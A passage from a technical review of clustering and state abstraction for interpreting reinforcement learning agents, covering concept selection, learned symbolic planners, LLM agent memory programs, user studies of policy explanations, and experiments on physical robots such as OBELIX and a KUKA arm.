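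The states in this group belong together because in both of them the robot can't continue and should call someone, even though the rooms, camera images and faults differ. A clustering algorithm that uses position would never find this group. Suppose the faults happen at 0 and 20 metres along the building, and the robot is working normally at 1 and 21 metres. Grouping the four states by whether the robot needs help gives an average silhouette score of −0.48. Grouping them by room gives 0.95, although each cluster then contains one state where the robot needs help and one where it is working normally.

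Bekkemoen and Langseth found something similar in Flappy Bird. The two clusters in which the bird usually flaps were spread across their map of the states and overlapped other clusters. They argue that this is hard to avoid when clusters capture how the agent behaves.

Whether "call for help" is an adequate description depends on what the overseer has to do. It is enough for a dispatcher who wants to predict how many calls will come in. A technician deciding whether to bring a charger or a new arm needs to know the cause. An engineer who wants to know whether the robot would call after losing a wheel needs the rule for which states belong to the group, and a list of past members may not show it.

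Grouping states by value also hides any difference that the reward leaves out. Suppose the arm is jammed because it has trapped someone's hand, and the designer set no penalty for injuries. The action values are still 8 and 7.2, so this state joins the same group, and the label makes it look as routine as a flat battery.

One solution is to keep the cluster but describe the states in it, for example as "battery dead or arm jammed". Saulières describes explanations of this kind, in which an algorithm finds a short formula for a cluster and translates it into ordinary language. The formula consists of *predicates*, yes/no statements that people already understand. Bekkemoen and Langseth object that people have to write the predicates, which is laborious and difficult in complex environments.

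### When a tidy label gives false confidence

A label that fits most of a cluster can hide the states that matter most for safety, like the single obstacle state in the collision example. If 1% of the states in a cluster called "path clear" are exceptions, an inspector who looks at 50 of its states at random has a 61% chance of missing every exception. The chance is probably higher if the inspector looks only at states near the centre, since exceptions are often unusual in other ways too.

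Testing the simplified description on more data helps only if the data include situations where it might fail. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to close brackets in the correct order. They then simplified the models' internal vectors by keeping only a few dimensions or replacing each vector with the nearest k-means centre. With four dimensions, a simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from it.

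Another simplification, which made the model focus on a single earlier bracket, instead did slightly better than the original on deeply nested brackets, so it would have made the original look more capable than it was. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps when they tested larger models that predict computer code on unfamiliar programming languages. The gaps were larger for predictions that depend on using one particular feature precisely. These experiments didn't involve robots, but safety checks on a robot often concern situations that are rare in the recorded data, where such gaps would matter most.

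People can also misjudge a completely accurate description. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to check rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules specified where the robots had to be and when, and participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win. Participants saw the rules as logical formulas, English text or decision trees.

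On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the rules were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. They were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss, and they were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. People who knew formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such rules, were somewhat more accurate but especially prone to overconfidence. The English text and the decision trees didn't make a significant difference.

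Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described rules of this kind as interpretable. No paper had tested this on anyone but its own authors. The experiment didn't use clusters, but checking a cluster's description for safety is a similar task, because the person has to look for a case where the description fails.

Clusters that nobody can name can still be useful. If an unnamed cluster predicts braking correctly in 99% of new states, and a cluster named "pedestrian ahead" does so in 80%, the unnamed one is more useful for anticipating when a vehicle will brake. Some safety checks also require names for only a few clusters. To find out whether a robot could get from its charging station to a flooded room, an engineer has to identify only the clusters for those two places, because a computer can search the transitions between clusters for a route.

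This argument depends on the groups staying faithful in unusual situations as well as familiar ones, and in Friedman and colleagues' experiments they did not. A person who doesn't know what the groups represent also has fewer ways to notice when they stop working. Anonymous groups are therefore best suited to predictions that someone can keep checking against what the agent does. They are much less useful for working out why the agent did something or whether it should have.

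### Choosing from a list of named concepts

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) groups states by properties that are named in advance. The agent describes each state by its answers to a few yes/no questions, called *concepts*, such as whether the paddle is above the middle of the screen. Neural networks called concept predictors answer the questions, and a policy chooses an action from the answers. If the policy receives only the answers, it can't distinguish between states with the same answers, so a set of concepts is a form of state abstraction.

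A concept can be clear to a person and still group together states that need different actions. Raman and colleagues give the example of four squares in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can stay or move one square either way, and it earns 1 for each step that it starts on square 1 or 3. If it knows only whether its square's number is even, it can stay on odd squares and move off even ones, which is optimal. With γ = 0.9, its average discounted return over the four starting squares is 9.5. If it knows only whether the number is divisible by 3, it can't distinguish square 1 from squares 2 and 4. It then leaves square 1 when it should stay, and its average return falls to 9.1.

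Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), picks concepts from a larger list:

1. Train an ordinary policy and estimate its action values.
2. For each pair of states, find the action whose values differ most between them. Call this difference D.
3. Choose up to k concepts that minimise the total D of all pairs with the same answers. The chosen concepts must also separate at least 75% of the pairs that have different best actions, or somewhat fewer if that is impossible.
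4. Train a new policy that receives only those concepts.

The guarantee is Abel and colleagues' bound of 2ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the largest D between any two states with the same answers. Raman and colleagues also prove that if the estimated action values are wrong by up to δ, the selected concepts have an ε at most 4δ above the best possible. With γ = 0.9, even a δ of 0.01 can add up to 8 to the bound, when an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 can earn a discounted total of at most 10.

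The proof that DRS finds the smallest possible ε needs an extra rule that counts a pair as separated only if every pair with a larger D is also separated. Raman and colleagues left this rule out of their main experiments because it was too strict and reduced performance in CartPole. Without it, the algorithm minimises the total D of the merged pairs, so it can make one very bad merge. Suppose one set of concepts merges a single pair with D = 50, and another merges 60 pairs with D = 1 each. The algorithm selects the first set because its total is 50 rather than 60, even though the merged pair might be a clear road and a road with an obstacle.

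They tested DRS on five simulated tasks, using a quarter of the available concepts in each, and compared it with choosing concepts at random and two simple rules for ranking them. With perfect concept predictors, DRS beat the best alternative by 159% in CartPole, 44% in an insulin-dosing task, 28% in MiniGrid and 5% in Boxing, but it did poorly in Pong. With predictors that worked from images, either DRS or a variant that accounts for prediction errors was best or close to optimal on all four tasks tested.

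These percentages compare ways of choosing concepts, so they don't measure how much reward the agent loses by using concepts at all. In CartPole, agents with two concepts scored at most 38 out of 100. With three concepts and 95% accurate predictors, they scored 77.

The concepts DRS selects can show a person what matters in a task. In MiniGrid, it chose three of the four concepts for the direction the agent faces, so a person can see that direction matters there. Both of the simple ranking rules missed these concepts. Named concepts also let a person correct the agent. Raman and colleagues tested this in simulation, without human participants. They corrected half of the predicted concepts, and agents with DRS concepts then earned the most reward on all four tasks.

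In these experiments, the concepts came from variables that people already understood, with thresholds to turn each one into yes/no questions. Raman and colleagues note that a language model could also write the list of concepts. DRS can only choose from that list. If no concept on it mentions obstacles, and the other concepts don't happen to distinguish a blocked road from a clear one, the agent will treat the two the same whichever concepts DRS selects.

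DRS also keeps the distinctions that the agent needs, which may not be the ones an overseer needs. In the call-for-help example, D is 0 for the dead battery and the jammed arm, so the algorithm doesn't have to keep them apart, even if the list has a concept for each. A technician would have to ask for those concepts separately.

The names don't make the whole agent readable, either, because the policy that turns concepts into actions is still a neural network with two hidden layers. The concept predictors also pass on their confidence instead of a plain yes or no, so two states with the same yes-or-no answers can still lead to different actions. Raman and colleagues prove that even if each predictor is wrong in only one state, the errors can, in the worst case, merge the two states that differ most.

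### Symbols without names

Ajith and Chamzas's system learns its own vocabulary from images. It uses STRIPS, a 1971 format for planning problems in which a state is a list of facts that are true or false. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, the facts it changes. A planning program can then search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

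People normally write the facts and rules by hand. STRIPS-WM receives only images taken before and after each action, along with a number that identifies the action. It learns the rest in three stages:

1. A neural network gives each image a discrete code, trained so that the code and the action predict the next code. Images with the same code form one group.
2. A solver gives each group a list of true/false facts and gives each action its preconditions and effects, so that the rules reproduce the recorded changes. It also treats an action that never occurred in a group as evidence that the action is impossible there, but allows exceptions.
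3. Another network learns to read the facts from new images.

The system found working plans for every test problem with three stackable blocks and every one with photographs of a real dinner table. On the simulated dinner table, it succeeded less often when the plans were longer. Its successes support the case for unnamed groups, since nobody named any of the facts.

The facts are named b0 to b8 for the blocks and b0 to b34 for the dinner tables. Ajith and Chamzas added readable names to the actions when they printed the rules, but the system itself worked only with numbers. In one printed rule for the blocks, the action "pick7" requires b8 to be true and makes it false. A person can follow that logic without knowing what b8 stands for.

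The printed rules for the blocks are short enough to decode by hand, assuming positions 1 to 3 are the bottoms of the three stacks, 4 to 6 the second level and 7 to 9 the top. Some facts have a simple meaning. For example, b8 is true only when all three blocks are on the first stack. But b0 is false if the first two stacks both have a block, or if the third stack has exactly two blocks and the gripper is empty, and true otherwise. No single fact indicates whether the robot is holding a block. The solver searched for facts that make the rules work with as few preconditions and effects as possible, and b0 meets that requirement but doesn't match anything a person would name.

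Ajith and Chamzas prove that when the solver needs no exceptions, its rules reproduce every recorded change and exclude every action it treated as impossible. They note that plans may still fail in the real environment. In one experiment, they stopped treating missing actions as evidence. The solver still reproduced every recorded change on both dinner tables, but it used only two distinct states, and no plan succeeded.

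With an incomplete vocabulary, the first network may give two different situations the same code, and the solver can't then separate them. Ajith and Chamzas tested this with LatPlan, an earlier system that had found only 13 groups for the 16 arrangements of the blocks. Adding their solver raised successful plans from 67 to 113 out of 600, but it couldn't restore the missing distinctions.

The other failure occurs when the robot meets a situation the vocabulary doesn't cover. In a physics simulation, a robot arm sometimes dropped an object between two of the permitted places on the table. None of the 101 learned states described this, so the facts STRIPS-WM read from the image became unreliable, and it never recovered. STRIPS-WM has to describe every image with the facts it has, whereas the prototype policies of Akrour, Tateo and Peters had a default action whose share rose in unfamiliar states.

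### Summaries written as programs

An agent built on a language model usually rereads everything it has seen and done before choosing each action. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replace this history with a short record that a Python program updates after every step:

sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁)

Here, sₜ is the new record, oₜ the latest observation, aₜ₋₁ the previous action and φ the program. In a household task, the record might contain the agent's location, what it is holding and where it has already looked.

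A language model writes the program. It starts with a program that collects the history, then proposes changes and combines parts of earlier programs. After each test, it receives feedback on what information seems to be missing. An acceptable program must keep the agent's success rate within 10% of the rate with the full history and produce a shorter record than the starting program. Among acceptable programs, the search favours those with higher success rates and shorter records.

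On 254 new tasks, each run three times, agents with these records succeeded 81.9% of the time, compared with 80.2% for agents with the full history, a difference small enough to be chance. The records reduced the text the agent had to read by up to 71% in household tasks and 57% in science tasks. An agent that kept only its most recent steps, with about the same amount of text, succeeded 71.9% of the time.

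The language model also supplies the names. The agent reads them as part of the record, so a confusing name could hurt its performance. But the search favours short records, and its instructions call for compact names. One program for tracking living things stores an organism's stage of life under "s" and the stage the agent last inspected under "is", so a person would need to read the code to know the difference.

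Even a clearly named field can mean less than its name suggests. In one program, the field "clean" becomes true if the agent gives a command to clean an object and the reply contains "you clean" or "cleaned". If the reply described the same event in other words, the object would stay marked as not clean. Someone can find this out by reading the program, which isn't possible with a coordinate from a neural network, but it may take a while because the programs range from 10 to 428 lines. The 10-line program is easy to read, but it stores the last 40 steps and hardly summarises anything. Chittepu and colleagues call the programs directly inspectable, but they don't report testing whether people understand them.

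The program is an exact account of what the agent remembers, but the language model that chooses the actions remains opaque. The program also doesn't explain the original agent, because Chittepu and colleagues require only that the new agent be similarly successful, and it may take different actions to succeed.

The agent can't recover anything the program doesn't store, because it no longer has the history. Nothing leads the search to add a field unless the agent does worse without it. For the household tasks, the search used 12 training tasks of each type. If leaving the oven on never caused a failure in those tasks, nothing would lead the search to add a field for it.

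What the agent writes about its decisions is a poor guide to which fields it needs. In the household tasks, it mentioned the target or goal more often than anything else in the record. Yet hiding those fields had no measurable effect in a test that covered both kinds of task, because the instructions already state the goal. In tasks that involve cleaning an object, the agent never mentioned the fields that record what is already clean. When the researchers hid those fields, its success rate fell from 73% to 4%. It found the right object, then kept cleaning it until it ran out of steps.

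## Do people understand an agent better when shown its clusters?

In several small studies, people answered questions about a simulated agent more accurately when they saw its clusters in a readable form. But "understanding" an agent can mean liking an explanation of it, predicting what it will do next, or noticing when it is wrong, and a person can do one of these without the others. Someone may like the explanation "the robot slows down near people" even if it is false, or correctly predict that a robot will turn left without realising that it should turn right. Most of the studies measured liking or some form of prediction, and very little of the evidence concerns whether people notice an agent's mistakes.

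### Grouping states by where the agent is heading

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2023) groups states by how the agent moves between them, and calls each group a *meta-state*. If the agent goes from one state to another in a single step with probability p, the method gives that step a length of −log p, so the shortest route is also the most likely one. For example, if the agent goes from A to B with probability 0.9 and from B to C with probability 0.8, the route from A to C through B has a length of 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. Going directly from A to C with probability 0.1 is longer, at 2.3.

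The method uses these distances to give each state a set of coordinates, then assigns it to the cluster with the lowest value of

(distance to the cluster's centre)² − η × (number of routes out of the cluster that pass through the state).

The designer chooses η. The second term pulls a doorway into the same cluster as the room whose exits depend on it. Within each cluster, the method then picks a few *strategic states*, which lie on many routes out of the cluster and are far from each other. In a grid of four rooms, the clusters matched the rooms almost exactly and the strategic states were the doorways. A person can read the result as "from this room, the agent heads for that door". Grouping the same squares by the agent's action gave scattered patches that were hard to describe.

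In a user study, Luss and colleagues trained two agents on a small version of Pacman. One earned rewards for eating food but not for catching the ghost, and the rewards were reversed for the other. Participants used explanations of each agent to judge whether its goal was eating, hunting or unclear. They answered ten questions with strategic states as the explanation and ten with rules from VIPER, a method that distils a policy into a decision tree. The researchers illustrated these rules with boards showing where Pacman, the ghost and the pill could be. They received 37 responses from people with technical backgrounds and discarded five that looked like repeated submissions.

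Participants identified the goal significantly more often with strategic states than with rules, and rated the strategic-state explanations higher. They answered "unclear" less than 5% of the time with strategic states and more than 25% with rules. If "unclear" counted as wrong, that difference alone could explain much of the gap in accuracy. For example, if people were right in 80% of the cases where they chose a goal, they would score about 76% with strategic states and 60% with rules. The two explanations also looked very different, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the way the states were grouped.

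Telling two goals apart is also easier than predicting an action. Someone might recognise that Pacman is hunting the ghost without knowing whether Pacman will go left or right.

### Predicting an action from a labelled graph

McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, tested predictions of the next action. Their method, Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries, adds words to the abstract policy graphs that Topin and Veloso, in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed:

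1. A person writes yes/no statements about the task, such as "at the bottom" or "moving left slowly", and marks which ones can't be true together.
2. The program records fewer than 500 steps of the agent's behaviour, along with the value the agent assigns to each state.
3. It mixes in artificial data spread evenly over the same space, and trains a decision tree to separate the real data from the artificial data. Regions with mostly real data become clusters. Pruning the tree merges them into fewer, larger ones.
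4. It chooses the version of the tree with the best balance between accurate values, predictable actions within each cluster, and a small number of clusters.
5. It labels each cluster with the statements that are true in more than a chosen share of its states.

An earlier method by Hayes and Shah used only statements that were true in every state of a group, so a single exception could rule out a useful description. CAPS allows exceptions, so a label can be false for some of the states it covers. A label can also give very little information, such as one for Cart Pole that includes the phrase "cart is either moving left or right".

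The study used Mountain Car and recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each worker saw a still image of the car, and some also saw one of three graphs. Those with a graph first chose the node they thought matched the image. The researchers then revealed the correct node and asked what the agent would probably do next.

| What people saw | Answers | Right node | Right action | Both right |
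|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso's graph | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues' graph | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS graph | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

In the best-known result from this study, people with CAPS got both answers right 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the next best graph. Those figures come from only the 20 slowest responses in each group. With all responses included, they are 70% and 16%, still a large difference. McCalmon and colleagues say they recruited 120 workers, but the table contains 163 answers. *A novel policy‑graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023), the extended version of the paper, gives the number of workers as 163.

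The car has three possible actions, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. Only one of the 33 people without a graph was right, which suggests that most of them made the same mistake, probably expecting the car to accelerate towards the goal. The researchers chose Mountain Car because the agent's behaviour is counterintuitive. A graph would probably help less in a task where people's first guess is usually right.

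The competing graphs had no text labels, although the one based on Zahavy and colleagues' method had pictures. The results on the first question therefore mainly show that people find a node more easily when it has a description. The second question is a fairer comparison, because by then everyone knew which node was correct. People with CAPS still did much better. One reason may be that McCalmon and colleagues put the actions on the arrows rather than in the nodes, which makes them easier to follow. To test whether CAPS also chooses better clusters, researchers would have to give every graph the same kind of labels and layout.

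Liu and colleagues ran a second study with about 50 university students, most of whom knew little or nothing about reinforcement learning. For this study, the researchers added the expected number of steps to the goal and the probability of failure to each node. In Mountain Car, 98% of the students correctly predicted the agent's action in a given node. But the graph showed the answer and there was no comparison group, so this mainly tests whether people can read the graph.

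### Choosing a strategy with a robot

A person who works alongside a robot has to know which plan it is following. Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, therefore cluster the strategies of whole teams. They represent each recorded game as a list of numbers, group the lists with k-means, and choose the number of clusters by silhouette score. For each cluster, they find *landmarks*, situations that every game in the cluster passes through. ChatGPT then writes a short description of what happens between one landmark and the next.

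The researchers tested this in person with 49 people from a university campus and a participant pool, and analysed data from the 43 who had no technical problems. The participants used a game controller to play two simulated games. In a maze, the person and the robot each had to fetch a jewel from behind a door that stayed open only while the other stood on a button. In a navigation game, the person and two robots had to cross paths without colliding. Participants saw landmark images, a video that paused at the landmarks, an ordinary video of the strategy, or no explanation.

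In the maze, both groups that saw landmarks finished their first game significantly faster than the group without an explanation, while the group that saw ordinary videos did not. In the navigation game, all three kinds of explanation helped. Participants who saw landmarks also tried more of the available strategies. But when participants later played with a new robot that didn't reveal its strategy, the explanations made no significant difference. Pandya and colleagues suggest that all the participants had already learned to adapt in the maze after several rounds of practice. With only 7 to 14 people per group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

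The ordinary videos came from the same clusters as the landmarks, so the difference in the maze reflects how the researchers presented a strategy, not how they found it. A faster first game doesn't prove understanding, because a person can follow a suggested plan without knowing why it works.

The maze robot was also unusually easy to explain because its planner moved from one landmark to the next, so the landmarks described its plan by design, unlike a post-hoc explanation. The researchers adopted this planner after a pilot study in which a policy learned from human games often failed with new partners. With one strategy, that policy finished the game with only a quarter of new partners.

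### Text without readers

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses clusters to answer questions such as "When will you uptilt?", asked of an agent that adjusts mobile phone antennas. A language model translates the question into a database search for the states in which the agent took that action. Predefined predicates convert each number in those states into a level such as "low" or "medium". An expert can set the boundaries between levels, or the program can choose boundaries that separate the agent's actions. K-means then groups the converted states. In each cluster, the program keeps the most common combinations of levels and reports every variable that has the same level in all of them. It joins the descriptions of different clusters with "or".

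The researchers evaluated the text only with automatic measures and had no participants. They counted the conditions in each explanation and the conditions that appeared under more than one action. They also converted the text into rules, measured how often the rules matched the agent's recorded actions, and used the rules to control the simulation.

In Mountain Car, using five levels per variable instead of two raised the match with the agent from 88% to 92%, but it also raised the average number of conditions from 8 to 16. For the antennas, the most accurate version had 20 conditions, and a single condition could mention interference, signal strength, throughput and other technical quantities. Terra and colleagues acknowledge that longer explanations may exhaust the reader. Their measures can't show whether someone would predict the agent better with the longer text or give up halfway through.

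A good match with recorded actions didn't guarantee good control either. In Cart Pole, rules that matched 73% of the actions earned only 17% of the highest score on average. In the antenna task, rules with a 70% match earned slightly more reward than rules with an 80% match.

### Preferring an explanation

Ratings are easier to collect than predictions, but the two can lead to different conclusions. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compared written summaries with videos of an agent's most important moments. A language model wrote the summaries from descriptions of recorded games, without using clusters. Of the 192 people whose responses were analysed, 75.5% preferred the text. Participants then used one kind of summary to pick out the right agent from three short videos. Those with text did not do significantly better than those with highlight videos, though they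 were significantly more confident for one of the three agents.

In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) measured only how useful people found an explanation. They analysed answers from 183 online workers, who saw images and videos of robots, including a real one. Some explanations gave an action's Q-value and others gave its probability of success. On a scale from 0 to 10, people with little knowledge of machine learning rated the Q-values 1.9 on average and the probabilities 7.6. They might have rated the probabilities just as highly if the robot had reported them incorrectly.

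Some evaluations of clusters have the same limitation. In *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*, the researchers showed 15 evaluators states already sorted by cluster, and the evaluators generally agreed that the clusters were meaningful. Agreeing that a group makes sense is easier than deciding where a new state belongs or predicting what the agent will do there.

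Confidence is also a poor measure of accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' Mountain Car study, confidence rose for 21 of 44 students (47.7% in the results table, although the abstract gives 68.2%) and fell for eight. All eight still predicted the agent's next action correctly.

### Noticing that the agent is wrong

An explanation of what an agent does may not show whether the action is a good one. The Mountain Car agent in the CAPS study stops accelerating when it is high on the left slope. McCalmon and colleagues call this strategy optimal, but the task subtracts a point for every step and does not penalize acceleration, so coasting there probably makes the trip longer than necessary. Someone who used the graph to predict "no acceleration" would answer correctly without noticing this possible mistake.

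Liu and colleagues came closest to testing whether people notice mistakes. Students could invent up to three situations for the agent and then judge whether it behaved optimally. Liu and colleagues grouped the students by whether their confidence rose, fell or stayed the same, and 83% to 97% of each group's judgments were correct. But if the agent behaved well in most of the situations, someone who always answered "optimal" could have scored about as high. Liu and colleagues leave explanations of faulty agents to future work. In Siu and colleagues' experiment with rules for capture the flag, people were usually wrong about the rules that allowed a loss. Good results with a competent agent may therefore not carry over to a faulty one.

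A better test would have people judge several agents, some with known faults, and compare those who see clusters with those who see only recordings. It would have to count false alarms as well as the faults people find, since someone who calls every agent faulty would never miss one. Overall accuracy would be misleading if few agents were faulty, because someone who never reported a fault would still usually be right.

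The existing tasks also differ from real robot supervision. People with a CAPS graph took almost two minutes on average to answer two questions about one still image, and a supervisor may have only seconds to stop a moving robot. Most participants were students, online workers or people with technical backgrounds, not trained operators. Pandya and colleagues used more realistic games, in which people had to act while the robots moved, but a collision on the screen couldn't hurt anyone. They suggest trying the method with physical robots, where a misunderstanding about strategy would affect people's safety.

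## Has any of this been tested on physical robots?

Since the early 1990s, researchers have used clusters and reduced coordinates to help physical robots learn. There is much less evidence that readable cluster-based controllers work on physical robots. Akrour, Tateo and Peters tested theirs only in simulation, and so did Deproost and colleagues. A decision tree, which also divides the state space into regions, has balanced a real pendulum, but it is too large for a person to read in full.

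### OBELIX pushes real boxes

Mahadevan and Connell ran their 1991 experiments on OBELIX, a physical three-wheeled robot 12 inches across. It sent its 18 yes/no readings by radio to a workstation, which sent back one of the five actions. The boxes were empty cartons.

The researchers divided the task into three behaviours, each with its own rewards. A behaviour higher in the table takes control from those below it whenever its condition holds.

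| Behaviour | When it controls the robot | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Getting unstuck | The robot has stalled, or did so in the last five steps | +1 for moving forward again, −3 for staying stalled |
| Pushing | The robot is touching a box, or did so in the last five steps | +1 for going forward in contact, −3 for losing the box |
| Finding | At all other times | +3 for going forward and detecting something close ahead, −1 for going forward without detecting anything |

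They compared two ways of sharing what the robot learned in one state with other states. The first used a weighted *Hamming distance*, which counts the readings that differ between two states. The program shortened each state's description to nine readings, then added 5 for a difference in contact or being stuck, 2 for a difference in a near sonar reading and 1 for any other. Two states counted as similar if the total was 2 or less, so a difference in contact always kept them apart. Whatever the robot learned in one state also updated the similar ones.

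The second method formed a separate set of clusters for each action. A cluster consisted of an action value and 18 probabilities, one for each reading being "yes". After each step, the program did the following:

1. It calculated how well the state matched each cluster by multiplying the probabilities of its readings. For a cluster with only three readings and probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the state "yes, yes, no" scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.65, and "yes, no, no" scores 0.16.
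2. If the score was above a threshold and the state's action value was close to the cluster's, it added the state to the cluster and updated the probabilities.
3. If no cluster matched, it started a new one.
4. It merged two clusters if their probabilities and their action values were both close.

To choose an action, the program averaged the values of the clusters, weighted by how well each matched the current state. The robot took the best action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

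The condition on action values could keep an obstacle state out of a cluster of harmless states that look like it. But early in training, most value estimates are probably still similar, so the condition would exclude few states. The program also never split clusters, so it couldn't undo an early mistake.

Each learning run lasted 2,000 steps, and the table shows how many of those steps the robot spent pushing a box. "One behaviour" means a single learner that was always in control and was rewarded only for pushing.

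| Method | One behaviour | Three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 35 | 72 |
| Hamming distance | 27 | 65 |

Dividing the task roughly doubled the amount of pushing, while the choice between clustering and Hamming distance changed it by only seven or eight steps. Even the best robot pushed a box on less than 4% of its steps. Mahadevan and Connell call these numbers low and attribute them partly to the difficulty of detecting boxes with sonar. At finding boxes, both methods beat random actions but did not match a hand-written program. Random actions worked well for getting unstuck, since thrashing around soon freed the robot.

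The experiment included no comparison with a learner that treated every state separately, so it doesn't measure how much grouping helped. Such a learner would probably have done badly, because 2,000 steps could update at most 0.15% of a table with 1.3 million entries.

Mahadevan and Connell warn that several parameters needed fine-tuning to make the clusters "semantically meaningful". The matching threshold is hard to set because the highest possible score varies between clusters. If each of a cluster's 18 probabilities is 0.9, a state that fits it perfectly scores 0.15. If each is 0.8, the score is only 0.018. A threshold that suits the first cluster would reject every state from the second.

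### Fewer numbers for touch

Chebotar, Kroemer and Peters (2014), in *Learning Robot Tactile Sensing for Object Manipulation*, combined clustering with PCA on a KUKA arm that had to scrape a surface gently with a spatula. A person first guided the arm through the movement while sensors in the gripper recorded the pressure. The researchers then raised the surface by 5 cm or put a ramp on it, and the robot had to learn how strongly to correct its movement when the pressure differed from the recording.

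The best correction could depend on the sensor, the direction of movement and the moment. With 64 sensor cells and 50 points along the movement, the robot would have to learn 3,200 weights for each direction, or 9,600 for all three. The researchers used PCA to reduce each pressure image to two coordinates. They then used *spectral clustering*, which groups items by how similar each pair is, to sort the images into three phases: moving towards the table, scraping, and moving back. This left one weight for each combination of coordinate, phase and direction, or 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 in total.

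At first, the robot pressed the spatula down too hard. After about 100 attempts, it scraped the raised surface with a suitable angle and force. The same policy worked when the researchers raised the surface to 7.5 cm.

The three clusters are unusually easy to interpret. On the raised surface, the robot learned the largest weights for the first phase, because the spatula touched the surface earlier than in the recording. On the ramp, it also learned substantial weights for the scraping phase. But the researchers chose three clusters after seeing three parts of the movement in a plot of the similarities, so this success may not carry over to tasks without such obvious phases. They also didn't train the robot with all 9,600 weights for comparison.

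*Stable Reinforcement Learning with Autoencoders for Tactile and Visual Data* (van Hoof, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compares reduced with unreduced input on a robot that used one fingertip to steady a pole on a platform that could tilt in two directions. The fingertip had 19 electrodes, and their readings from 12 successive moments gave 228 numbers, which an autoencoder reduced to three coordinates. The autoencoder also had to predict the next readings from the current coordinates and the robot's action, so the coordinates had to capture how the situation changes. The researchers retrained it as the robot improved, giving recent data more weight.

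The pole started 5 degrees from the centre, and the trained robot brought it to within 1 degree on average. With all 228 numbers, the robot did very poorly. The reduction helped this learning algorithm, which judges how similar states are by the distance between them and is therefore sensitive to noise when there are many inputs. A different algorithm might have worked better on the raw data.

In a plot of the three learned coordinates, the platform's two tilt directions were at right angles to each other. The researchers could see this because they coloured the points by tilt angle, which separate sensors measured. The robot's policy never received those angles, although the reward depended on them.

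### A humanoid that learned in simulation

Movements shown on a physical robot are sometimes learned on a computer first. In *Using Dimensionality Reduction to Exploit Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, Bitzer, Howard and Vijayakumar (2010) taught a small humanoid, the KHR-1HV, to lift an object with both hands while avoiding an obstacle. They moved the robot into seven poses by hand and reduced its 19 joint angles to two coordinates. The learning algorithm then searched for a path in these two coordinates, using a geometric model of the robot to calculate the rewards. The physical robot only carried out the finished movements.

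The choice of reduction determined whether the robot stayed upright. PCA reproduced the poses quite well, but its remaining errors made the robot lean too far back and fall when moving between poses. A nonlinear method called the Gaussian process latent variable model (GPLVM) reproduced the poses almost perfectly. A low average error in the joint angles is therefore not enough to show that a reduction is safe to use on a robot.

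A simulation helps explain the difference. Two arms had to keep their hands a fixed distance apart, as if carrying a ball. In random poses generated from the reduced coordinates, the hands were the right distance apart 61% of the time with the GPLVM and 5% with PCA. The joint angles that keep the hands at this distance form a curved surface, which PCA can only approximate with a flat one. When the state was the hand positions instead of the joint angles, the relationship was linear and PCA did slightly better than the GPLVM.

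Learning in two coordinates also limited the robot to movements that resembled the demonstrations. This sped up learning by ruling out many useless movements, but it could also rule out the best movement, or every workable one. Bitzer and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator could adjust the poses and repeat the reduction if that happens.

### The attempt to move SODA to a real gripper

Provost, Kuipers and Miikkulainen (2006), in *Developing navigation behavior through self-organizing distinctive state abstraction*, introduced a method called SODA and tested it on a simulated robot in a T-shaped room. The robot's state was 180 distance readings from a laser. SODA has three phases:

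1. The robot moves at random while a clustering algorithm finds a set of prototypes, which are typical patterns of readings.
2. The program builds long actions. In each one, the robot repeats a small movement until a different prototype is the closest match, then makes small adjustments until it matches that prototype as well as possible.
3. The robot learns the task using only these long actions.

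The adjustments deal with a common problem in clustering. The robot's heading may differ by a few degrees between two states in the same cluster, so driving straight ahead from them can lead to very different places. If the robot first moves to the best match, it starts its next action from almost the same position each time.

The robot could reach its goal in as few as nine long actions, compared with at least 300 small movements. It learned much faster with the long actions, although its final routes took significantly more than 300 small movements. Most of the extra movements came from the robot trying each small movement and undoing it to find which one improved the match.

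This would be harder on a physical robot. The simulator didn't model acceleration, so the robot started and stopped instantly. Real wheels can slip, and undoing a movement may not return the robot to exactly the same place. The first phase alone took 500,000 steps at ten steps per second, or about 14 hours without a break.

In *Generalization of the Self-Organizing Distinctive State Abstraction*, Kornfilt and Mansbach (2010) tried to apply SODA to a new task and a real robot. A Pioneer robot with a camera and a gripper had to pick up a red block and put it in front of a green object. The simulated objects were pure red, green and blue, but the real Lego blocks and drawer weren't, so the researchers had to add colour filters. The real camera also couldn't point low enough to see an object deep inside the gripper.

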